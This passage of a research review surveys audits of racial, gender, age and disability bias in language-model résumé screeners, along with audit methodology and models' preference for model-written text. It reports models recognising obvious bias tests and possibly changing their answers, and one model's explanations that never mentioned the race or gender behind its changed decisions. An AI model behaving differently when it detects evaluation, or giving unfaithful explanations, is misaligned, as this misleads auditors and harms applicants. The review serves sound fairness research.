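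Alignment removed a pro-White gap in those two models, but most of the base models had little or no such gap. Wang and colleagues may have found larger and more uniform effects because they stated each candidate's race and gender. Stating race makes it obvious that the choice involves race, and a model trained to avoid discrimination may react to that.

None of these audits includes a flagship model released in the second half of 2026.

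### Salaries, job suggestions and recommendations

Employers might ask a model to judge more than whether to interview someone. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest ten jobs and write a short recommendation for twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. The twelve versions covered two genders and six racial or ethnic groups but kept the same work history, education and skills. Each model answered once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training.

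The male versions received higher average salary estimates than the female versions in all ten combinations of model and role. The difference ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average. The male average was also higher in each of the six groups.

However, the versions differed in how they described the applicant as well as in names and pronouns. A male version might describe the applicant as "technical" and a "technical lead", and the matching female version as "understanding" and a "people manager". Keita and colleagues chose this wording because people often describe men and women this way. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, they took 300 of the résumés and swapped the descriptions, so that some female names appeared with the male-coded wording and vice versa. They call the name, title and pronouns together the identity header.

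The table shows how much each part raised the salary estimate, with significant effects in bold. GPT-3.5 is missing because OpenAI had retired it.

| Model | Recruiter: male header | Recruiter: male-coded wording | Senior expert: male header | Senior expert: male-coded wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% | **+1.03%** | −0.19% | **+1.49%** |
| DeepSeek | **+1.47%** | **+1.03%** | +0.45% | **+1.51%** |
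| Llama | **+1.33%** | **+2.34%** | **+1.99%** | **+1.68%** |
| Mistral | **+1.19%** | **+2.48%** | +0.47% | **+2.85%** |

The wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the header did so in only four. Keita and colleagues report that the header accounts for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, but that range covers only the four cases where its effect is significant. Averaged over all eight, the header adds about 0.8% and the wording about 1.8%, so the header's share is closer to 30%.

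The part due to wording isn't necessarily bias. The male-coded descriptions included "senior manager" and "board committee chair", and an employer might reasonably pay more for such experience. The headline range of 0.98% to 2.82% therefore overstates what a man gains from his name and pronouns alone. It may still describe what happens to real applicants, if men and women present themselves this differently.

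Salary differences by race were less consistent. For the ordinary recruiter, GPT-3.5 produced significant differences in 19 of 30 comparisons between groups, while Llama produced none. On average, Asian versions of the résumé ranked highest and White and Native American versions lowest. Models also failed to recognise those last two groups most often, so the ranking may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signalled a minority background.

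The job suggestions differed only slightly by gender. The first job listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for male versions of a résumé. The lists for male and female versions shared few exact job titles, but in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, running the same prompt twice produced no more overlap than changing the gender did.

The recommendations used more words for warmth about women and more words for assertiveness about men. Most of this difference came from repeating words that Keita and colleagues had put into only one version. When they removed those words, the differences shrank sharply, although DeepSeek kept most of its difference in warmth in the role of the ordinary recruiter. With the wording held fixed, the identity header had a significant effect on only one of 16 measures of warmth and assertiveness, where the male header made the recommendation less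 assertive.

Telling the model to act as a senior expert with fairness training did not reliably narrow the salary gap. It significantly narrowed the gap in seven of 15 comparisons and widened it in two.

### More interviews, lower pay

Gerszberg and colleagues gave models résumés and asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay. Most of the models rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them lower salaries. The average pay gap across industries was under 3%, similar in size to Keita and colleagues' results.

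The model answered each question in a separate request, without access to its other answers, so the answers did not have to agree. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 women and 48 of 100 men, and estimates pay at $80,000 for every woman and $81,600 for every man. The hiring gap comes from a few borderline applicants, while the pay gap comes from a small difference in every estimate.

The two questions may also draw on different parts of a model's training. A yes-or-no hiring decision looks like a case of possible discrimination, and Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that models overcompensate when they risk giving a biased answer. A salary estimate is closer to a prediction of what the market pays. In 2024, American women working full time earned 84 cents for each dollar paid to men, and a model trained on text about that labour market could reproduce some of that gap. This explanation is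 plausible, but neither team tested it.

For some models, the two studies' results may not conflict. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' audit and estimated higher pay for the male versions in Keita and colleagues' main experiment, but its preference for men disappeared once both versions used the same descriptions. DeepSeek is a better example of a real conflict. It favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points, yet in the role of an ordinary recruiter it estimated 1.47% more pay for a male name and pronouns when the wording was otherwise the same. The two teams may have used different versions of the model.

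An employer who used one model both to choose whom to interview and to set pay offers could interview more women but offer them slightly less. An audit of interview decisions alone would miss the lower offers.

### Age and disability

Older applicants did worse with every aligned model that Bone and colleagues tested. They changed a profile's graduation date to suggest an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. The older version was between 1.2 and 12.7 points less likely to win a comparison with another candidate. Alignment increased the penalty in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average across all ten. For Olmo 3, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the penalty rose from about 5 points to about 10 during the stage when the model learns from example answers.

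Part of the penalty for older candidates may arise because the profiles listed a current job title but not the years spent in each job, so an older candidate seems to have taken longer to reach the same title. Even so, the age effect is more consistent across models than any effect of race or gender in the same experiment.

That uniformity matters to someone who applies to many employers. Human employers differ in their biases, so an applicant unfairly rejected by one company may do better at the next. With the base models, Bone and colleagues found that 5.6% of applicants lost most of their comparisons in at least nine of the ten models. The share was 17.3% with the aligned models, mainly because they agreed more about qualifications. It was 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger.

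The evidence on disability is less uniform. Wang and colleagues found an average penalty of 6%, but it varied between models, and some favoured disabled candidates. The average is also much smaller than their human benchmark, an analysis of many field experiments in which employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. Wang and colleagues link the penalty to the data used for alignment. In the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, conversations that argue for a group's equality covered disability 40% less often than race. That fits the pattern, but it comes from one family of models and does not prove the cause.

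*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) found that models consistently favoured candidates who stated they had no disability, even over candidates who declined to say. Declining to answer therefore does not protect an applicant from the penalty, but employers can prevent it by not showing the model the disclosure form.

### Applicants in more than one group

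Separate averages for race and gender can hide how a particular combination of the two fares. For example, the 2025 audit by An and colleagues found a disadvantage for Black men but an advantage for women. A more recent audit, *Bias in the Tails* (2026), found different groups at the bottom. GPT-4o-mini gave White and Asian men the lowest average job-fit scores and Black and Hispanic women the highest.

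Wang and colleagues tested whether combinations of race and gender have effects beyond the separate effects of each, and found no significant ones. In their results, the two advantages add up on the logarithmic scale. A Black woman gets 0.119 for gender and 0.079 for race, so an aligned model is about 22% more likely to choose her than an otherwise identical White man.

Bone and colleagues found that Black women's advantage was not always the sum of the separate advantages for being Black and for being a woman. With Baidu's Ernie 4.5, a young Black man and a young White woman each had an advantage of about 3 points over a young White man, but a young Black woman's advantage was only about 2 points, not the 6 that adding the two would give. Four of the ten aligned models gave Black women significantly less than the sum, and one, Qwen 3.5, gave them more.

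## Why audits of similar models disagree

Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B advanced Black applicants 1.04 points more often than White ones, a statistically significant gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested the same model on hiring decisions and found no clear racial gap in its ratings or rankings. Both results may be right, because the two teams used different applicants, prompts and measures, and such choices can create a gap, hide one or reverse it.

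### Rating one applicant or ranking several

The task affects the result, since Keita and colleagues found that a model that favours women for interviews gave higher salary estimates for men. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) proposed that the format of the question matters too. It gave fourteen models requests for help with rent, medical bills or the cost of education, and used names to suggest each claimant's race and gender. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White ones, and Black claimants had no advantage or disadvantage. An auditor would conclude from the ratings alone that the models favour minorities, but might conclude the opposite from the rankings alone.

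Both effects are tiny and concern charity. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Qwen3.5-397B and four other recent models: Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each domain, they combined each of 12 invented profiles with each of 40 names, which suggested four racial or ethnic groups and two genders.

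The models rated single profiles from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no answers about them, and ranked sets of four with ties allowed. Some sets were openly paired, with one profile repeated under four names. In the others, which were disguised, the four profiles differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. No single disguised set looked like an audit, but the effects of quality and position canceled out across all of them.

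The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in three formats in each of three domains. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for multiple tests. In hiring, the callback gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, and there was no detectable difference in the rankings either.

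The ratings are less clear-cut. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half of Lukk's figure, in the same direction. In lending, they scored 0.045 points higher, three standard errors from zero. That difference would easily be significant in a single planned test, but not after correcting for 36 tests. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a reader could take these numbers as a small, consistent advantage for Black names. Their audit is good evidence against a large reversal, but it does not prove that ratings are neutral.

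### What a null result rules out

An audit that finds nothing is informative only if it could have found something. Its minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that it would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass it four times out of five. For hiring callbacks, the standard error was 0.167 points, so the limit is about 0.47 points. A gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12 points would almost certainly have shown up.

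But that limit applies to the average of five models. If Qwen3.5-397B had a gap of 1.04 points and the other four had none, the average would be only about 0.2 points, so the pooled result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding for that one model.

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and trying to recover them.

| Disparity planted | Disparity recovered | 95% interval |
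|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but only the two larger disparities are distinguishable from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067 places is in the range where the method was unreliable.

After seeing their first results, the researchers collected 3,000 more rankings for hiring. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a size chosen in advance. Based on this test, any ranking difference between Black and White applicants in hiring is probably below 0.052 places, which is less than Lukk's 0.067. In lending and triage, the minimum detectable effects were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed there.

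The comparison is also mismatched because Lukk's penalty affected Asian claimants, while the tight limit applies to Black applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant ranking penalty for Asian applicants, but they do not report an equally tight limit for that group.

### Identical applications and the order of the list

The models gave all four applicants equal ranks in every openly paired set. Lukk had found a similar pattern when models divided $10,000 among claimants. The median model split the money equally every time when the requests differed only in the claimants' race, but only 2% of the time when the requests also described different situations.

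Lukk suggested that models may recognise an obvious bias test and respond by treating everyone alike. In support, Lukk noted that models rarely split money equally between claimants who differed only in what had caused their need. However, that cause is a plausible reason to give someone more or less. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, sets of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the models tied all of those as well. The ties may therefore simply reflect identical qualifications.

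The researchers checked whether the models recognised the tests by showing each model its own earlier request in a new session and asking what the request was for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models classified every openly paired set as a fairness test. But they also chose that answer for 74% of disguised sets that contained no racial or gender contrast, so the list probably suggested it. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of openly paired sets as bias tests, but only 2% of disguised sets and none of the single applications.

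These models therefore easily recognise an obvious side-by-side test, and disguising it works fairly well. It is unknown whether recognising a test changes the ranking. The models also described 89% of the hobby and neighbourhood sets as bias tests, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of recognising a test from that of reading identical applications.

If an auditor forbids ties, the model has to rank four applications that are identical except for the names. If the names have no effect, only the applications' positions in the list can determine the ranking. If the model tends to favour whoever comes first and the auditor always lists the White name first, the result will look like racial bias. Rotating the names removes this error on average, but most of the individual rankings will still be arbitrary.

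Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties for this reason. But a tie can hide a weak preference that a forced choice would reveal, so their result does not refute audits that required a strict order.

Position mattered even when the applicants differed in quality. The first applicant in a disguised set gained 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine rankings. That is nearly twice the largest effect of race or gender on the same scale, although the estimates are too uncertain to show that position matters more. The problem may be worse with longer lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which did not study hiring, models' choices moved further towards the start of the list as it got longer.

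### Adding a company and a shortlist

Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts were short and named no employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such details can matter a lot. They took real IT résumés, varied the names and pronouns, and asked eight models whether to interview each applicant.

Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned against discriminating in either direction, and the longest explained why favouring any group is unfair. With a simple prompt, these instructions seemed to work, as all four downloadable models had racial gaps below 2 points.

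Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. Meta's text raised the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those three to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet. The largest gaps were about 12 points, and every gap favoured Black or female applicants.

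To test whether the diversity language on Meta's page caused the effect, the researchers deleted that language and found gaps of similar size. The gaps also ran in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

Part of the increase may come from the models being more selective in the realistic setting. The four downloadable models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants with the simple prompt, but between 40% and 83% in the realistic setting, which is closer to what an employer filling a shortlist would do. The prompts still lacked the detailed job description that a real screener would normally have.

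These results are compatible with Vohra and Ravikiran's because the two studies share no models and the later one did not test company descriptions or strict shortlists. Newer models may no longer react this way, but a null result from short prompts cannot show that.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams, describing the government experience as transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing the government and military background as a weakness. This model's decision changed with the applicant's identity on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

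### Editing race and gender out of the model

Because instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers, called an activation. Their method, affine concept editing, finds the part of the activation that varies with race or gender and sets it to a neutral value. The method has four steps, shown here for race.

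1. They run the model on invented texts about Black and White people and calculate the average activation for each group, *r*₁ and *r*₂.
2. They subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual variation, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, *u*, associated with race.
3. They find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: *b* = ½(*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*).
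4. While the model reads an application, they replace every activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

The quantity *v* · *u* measures how far an activation lies along the race direction. If one group averages 4 and the other 2, the edit sets the value to the midpoint, 3, for everyone and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers do the same for gender, in every layer of the model.

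In the four downloadable models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. It also worked when a résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, instead of Georgetown or Emory. Deleting names would not remove that identity cue.

The edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the realistic setting also rose from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but closing a 12-point gap could not explain a rise this large, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient. The edit requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor running its own model would have but a manager using a chatbot's website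 would not.

### Finding bias that isn't there

Vohra and Ravikiran took their profiles from *AgentFairBench*, by Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), who found a statistical mistake in their own earlier draft. They had scored each profile under six kinds of name, covering three racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They compared this gap with how much the score changed when they sent the same request twice. The gap was about 2.4 times as large as that change, which they took as a sign of substantial bias.

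The comparison was unfair because the gap between the highest and lowest random numbers in a group tends to be wider in a larger group. The gap averages about 1.9 for two dice and about 4.1 for six. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*, the expected gap is 1.128*σ* for two scores and 2.534*σ* for six. The second is about 2.25 times the first (2.534 / 1.128), so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two.

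Even at temperature zero, one model returned two different decisions for three identical requests. Morla and colleagues therefore repeat each request to estimate how far six scores would spread by chance. They also shuffle the group labels within each profile thousands of times and count how often the group averages then differ as much as they do in the real data.

With this method, four of 34 tests were significant after correction, and all four concerned hiring. In each, names suggesting White men had the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. Vohra and Ravikiran measured an advantage of 0.047 points for Black names on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 1.2% of the scale's range. The measures are not identical, but the estimates are similar in size and direction, even though one team reported a small effect and the other a null result.

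Random variation may also exaggerate one of Lukk's findings. The average racial gap in money awarded was $36 in obvious tests and $121 in disguised ones. These are averages of absolute gaps, so random differences between models cannot cancel out. Random differences can be larger in disguised tests because the models seldom split the money equally.

When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instruction, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. The cause was a flaw in how they had matched names to applications. Under the original wording, the applications given Black names averaged 2.96, while those given White names averaged 3.39. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

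### When a poor screener looks fair

Webster tested thirteen versions of eight AI services in 2025. One of them, the standard version of Grok 3, closely resembled Screener A, the imaginary model that looks fair because it cannot tell applicants apart. Grok 3's average score for the finance résumé was the same under every group of names, and so was its average score for the human-resources résumé.

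Webster then sent the models résumés that didn't match the job. For a human-resources manager's post, Grok scored the human-resources résumé 92, a banking call-centre manager's 92 and a finance manager's 89. ChatGPT's standard version scored them 83, 61 and 24.

A second test shows that Grok was responding to the financial terms themselves. Webster wrote two résumés for a finance director post, both from people who had worked only in the service industry. One was ordinary, and the other was full of financial terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the ordinary résumé 15 and the absurd one 92, while ChatGPT gave both low scores and described the absurd one as satirical or incoherent.

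Grok could therefore reject an unsuitable applicant, but only if the résumé lacked the right vocabulary. The models tested were free versions from 2025, and newer ones may do better. An employer can easily run the same test on any screener.

### Checks for a defensible audit

Each check in the table addresses a problem that at least one of these teams encountered.

| Check | Problem it addresses |
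|---|---|
| Plant known disparities and report the smallest detectable gap for each model | Vohra and Ravikiran's method could not reliably detect planted disparities of 0.10 or less, and averaging five models can hide a gap in one |
| Test the format the employer will use | Lukk's models favoured minorities in ratings but not in rankings |
| Rotate the order of applicants | The first applicant listed gained 0.11 places |
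| Include disguised comparisons | Models tied every set of identical applications and usually recognised the test |
| Use the employer's real prompt, company details and shortlist size | Gaps of up to 12 points appeared in models that had seemed fair |
| Compare decisions as well as reading explanations | Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or gender in 63 changed decisions |
| Repeat identical requests and compare equal numbers of scores | Six scores spread 2.25 times as far as two, even without bias |
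| Confirm that every group received equally strong applications | Uneven matching produced a false gap of 0.32 points |
| Add unqualified and keyword-stuffed résumés | Grok treated all names alike but gave 92 to an absurd résumé |

Most of these checks are cheap. Morla and colleagues recommend testing at least 36 profiles, three times each with each kind of name, to detect moderate differences. Their full public test sent 1,080 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and cost about $2.20. It is harder to get the employer's actual prompt and cut-off, which outside researchers rarely have.

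## Whether models favour model-written résumés

Auditors can also use the paired design to test whether it matters who wrote an application. They keep the applicant's history fixed, have a language model write one version and a person the other, and ask a screener to choose. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing, is harder to test than the effect of a name because two versions of a text are seldom equally good, and because it is easy to confuse with a preference for any model's writing.

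### One applicant, two summaries

The most widely reported test in hiring is Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). The researchers started with 2,484 anonymised résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site. Job seekers in 24 occupations had written them before language models came into wide use. Cleaning the data left 2,245 résumés with an executive summary, the short opening paragraph in which applicants describe themselves.

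Xu and colleagues changed only this summary, in three steps.

1. They remove the human-written summary and give a model the rest of the résumé.
2. The model writes a new summary of 30 to 80 words.
3. The same model, now acting as the screener, receives both summaries in random order, labelled A and B, and answers with the letter of the stronger one.

They repeated this with nine models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo, three of Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-72B and Mistral-7B. The two smallest Llama models are too weak for most employers to use, but they show whether the effect depends on model size.

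### What a bias of 82% means

Xu and colleagues use two measures from research on demographic fairness. The first, statistical parity, compares how often the screener chooses each kind of text:

bias = *P*(chosen | own text) − *P*(chosen | human text)

The screener must choose one of the two summaries, so if it chooses its own with probability *p*, the bias is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. A bias of 82% therefore means that the screener chooses its own summary about 91 times in 100. Xu and colleagues describe such figures as the percentage by which a model is "more likely" to select its own résumé. This understates the effect, because 91 choices against 9 is about ten times as many, not 82% more.

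A screener might choose its own summary simply because it is better written. The second measure, equal opportunity, therefore counts only cases in which the summary in question is the better one of its pair:

bias = *P*(chosen | own text, better) − *P*(chosen | human text, better)

Here the "better" summary is the one a human evaluator would choose. Suppose people prefer the model's summary in 60 of 100 pairs and the human-written summary in the other 40. If the screener chooses its own summary in 57 of the 60 (95%) but the human-written one in only 8 of the 40 (20%), the bias is the difference, 75 percentage points.

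The researchers estimated this second measure in two ways. The first is a regression that adjusts for features a program can count, such as length, tone, use of pronouns and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The advantage that remains for the screener's own text is a coefficient, *β*, which they convert back into a difference in probabilities:

bias = *e*^*β* / (1 + *e*^*β*) − 1 / (1 + *e*^*β*)

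For GPT-4o, *β* is 2.305, which gives an adjusted bias of 82%. Across the six larger models, the adjusted bias ranges from 67% to 82%. This range has been the paper's main result since its revision in February 2026. The 2025 conference abstract gave 68% to 92%.

The adjustment is weaker than it sounds because the regression counts any unmeasured difference between summaries as self-preference. For example, two summaries can have the same length and tone even though one is specific and the other vague.

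For the second estimate, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 paid annotators through the website Prolific. Each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them, rated both summaries on qualities such as clarity and conciseness, and chose the better one. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries over human ones, even when the annotators preferred the human version. This is better evidence against the idea that the models just write better, but it is limited because only three annotators judged each comparison. The annotators, unlike the models, could also check summaries against the full résumé.

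### Different facts as well as different words

Xu and colleagues showed the screener only the two summaries because everything else in the two résumés was identical. But the summaries did not contain the same facts. In one example, the human-written summary describes someone friendly and analytical who wants a job in customer service. GPT-4-turbo's version mentions a degree, two languages, skill with Microsoft Office and high customer-satisfaction ratings, all taken from elsewhere in the résumé. A recruiter who saw only the summaries could reasonably choose the second, but one who read the whole résumé would find those details in either case.

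A second experiment deals with much of this problem by asking each model to polish the human summary without adding or removing information. This is also closer to what many applicants ask of a chatbot. The table shows each model's bias towards its own text over the human original, before and after the regression adjustment.

| Screener | New summary, raw | New summary, adjusted | Polished summary, raw | Polished summary, adjusted |
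|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 81.9% | 79.2% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.3% | 78.9% | 92.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 95.9% | 78.0% | 79.2% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5% | 71.6% | 90.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 67.9% | 88.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0% | 66.9% | 91.2% | 63.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0% | 28.0% | 50.2% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.1% | 11.6% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
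| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.2% | −1.4% | −11.0% | −5.9% |

With polished summaries, GPT-4o's adjusted bias fell from 82% to 49%, meaning it chose its own text about 74 times in 100 instead of 91. Some of the original effect therefore probably came from the extra facts. A large preference for the models' wording remained, although the polishing sometimes changed the claims too. In one published example, Llama-3.3-70B changed an applicant "motivated to maintain customer satisfaction" into one "dedicated to delivering exceptional customer satisfaction".

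The smallest model had almost no bias, choosing its own new summaries 48% of the time, about what chance would produce. That isn't a reason to use it, because, like Screener A, it may be unable to tell the texts apart.

The screeners also had no job post. They were told to choose the stronger résumé in general, while an employer wants to know who fits a particular job. The result of 91 in 100 describes a 2024 model's choice between two short paragraphs about the same person, not the odds an applicant faces when a screener reads a whole application.

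### The screener's own writing or any model's

In all of these pairs, the screening model had written the model-written summary itself. Xu and colleagues never asked GPT-4o to choose between a human-written summary and one by DeepSeek-V3. If GPT-4o had chosen DeepSeek-V3's summaries as often as its own, its preference would be for model-written text in general.

They did compare three models' summaries with one another. In this table, a positive number means the screener preferred its own text, and a negative number means it preferred the other model's.

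| Screener | Rival writer | Raw bias | Adjusted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +27.7% | +12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.3-70B | +68.5% | +15.5% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39.1% | −17.9% |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | +45.0% | +4.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7% | +1.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | +1.6% | −3.4% |

GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own about 70% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's less often, about 64% of the time.

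A little algebra gives a rough estimate of how much of this is self-preference. Let *q* be the advantage that DeepSeek-V3's summaries have with both screeners, and let *s* be the extra advantage that each screener gives its own text. Using the adjusted figures:

*q* + *s* = 12.0 (DeepSeek-V3 as screener)

−*q* + *s* = −17.9 (GPT-4o as screener)

Adding the two equations gives *s* ≈ −3 points, so self-preference isn't needed to explain these results. The same calculation gives about 9 points for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, and about 1 point for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The average across the three pairs is roughly 2 points, or 16 with the raw figures. Against human text, the same three models had adjusted biases of 72% to 82% and raw biases above 95%. The calculation assumes that both screeners in a pair favour their own text equally, which may not be true, but that assumption can't explain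 such a large gap between the averages and the biases against human text.

None of the three models significantly favoured its own writing over another model's, using the human annotators' choices as the baseline. But the estimate for Llama-3.3-70B against GPT-4o ranged from −22% to +47%, so the annotators' data were too imprecise to reveal a moderate effect.

The paper's abstract nevertheless says that models consistently prefer their own résumés to those "produced by alternative models". A press summary from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, where Xu is a doctoral candidate, calls this effect smaller and less consistent (*AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work*, 2026). That description is more accurate, although GPT-4o preferred both other models' polished summaries to its own.

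*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) makes the missing comparison, but outside hiring. It asked models to choose between human and model descriptions of the same product or academic paper, and they mostly preferred the model's. The version published in 2025 covers 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. Five models each described every item, and each then chose between every model's description and the human one, with the pair shown in both orders. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. Human judges did so only 36% of the time, so the models were not simply choosing what people consider better writing.

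Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed these data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* to look for self-preference. He compared how often a model chose its own descriptions with how often the other four models' descriptions won or lost under the same conditions. The comparison adjusts for some writers being more popular and some judges being more inclined towards model text.

| Items described | Model text chosen when judging its own | Model text chosen when judging another model's | Difference in points |
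|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

Across all three sets, the difference was 1.9 points. To check whether chance could produce it, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of them, the difference was at least as large as the observed one, so the result is not statistically significant. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

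Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. However, the data are public, and the conclusion fits the results for résumés. It implies that an applicant can probably gain most of the advantage by using any capable model, without guessing which one the employer uses. It also implies that an employer cannot remove the disadvantage to human writers just by choosing a screener from a different developer than the one applicants use.

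### Recognition or familiarity

Xu and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from self-recognition, a model's ability to detect, at least implicitly, that it wrote a text. The idea goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who studied three models that wrote and judged summaries. According to Xu and colleagues, that study found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 had some ability to recognise their own output, and that models that were better at this favoured their own output more.

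That correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. Żatuchin cites a rival explanation from Wataoka and colleagues (2024), based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity because it is made of words to which the model assigns high probability. Wataoka and colleagues found that models gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, whoever had written it. A model could therefore favour its own writing without recognising it. The same effect could also explain a preference shared between models, if models trained on similar text assign low perplexity to similar sentences.

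Żatuchin reviews other evidence against self-recognition as the main cause. Two teams found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. In another study, 20 models judged pairs of texts of equal quality, and eight favoured their own text while nine favoured the other. Telling a model that it wrote a text can change the score it gives, but a résumé doesn't normally name the model that wrote it.

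Part of the self-preference in earlier studies was a statistical error. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four well-known experiments with a stricter baseline. When a judge model cannot identify the right answer, it may choose its own wrong answer, but it might just as easily choose another model's wrong answer, so only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. This uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The criticism matters most for small differences between models. It can hardly explain why GPT-4o chose its own new summaries over human ones almost 99 times in 100.

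Screeners also react to presentation when authorship is not in question. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, varied the wording, structure and polish of résumés but kept the evidence of competence the same. Llama-3.1-8B, whose decisions best matched the candidates' competence, still reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs of candidates. Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%, not far below the 50% expected from random choice. Both are small models, and larger ones may be steadier. A screener this sensitive to presentation can favour one writer's text over another's even if it cannot identify the writer.

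### Ten résumés for four places

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting to estimate how the bias would affect it. In each run, they took five people from one occupation and entered each person twice, once with the human-written summary and once with one written by the screener. The screener then chose four of the ten entries. They ran this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B as screeners. An unbiased screener would choose two entries of each kind on average.

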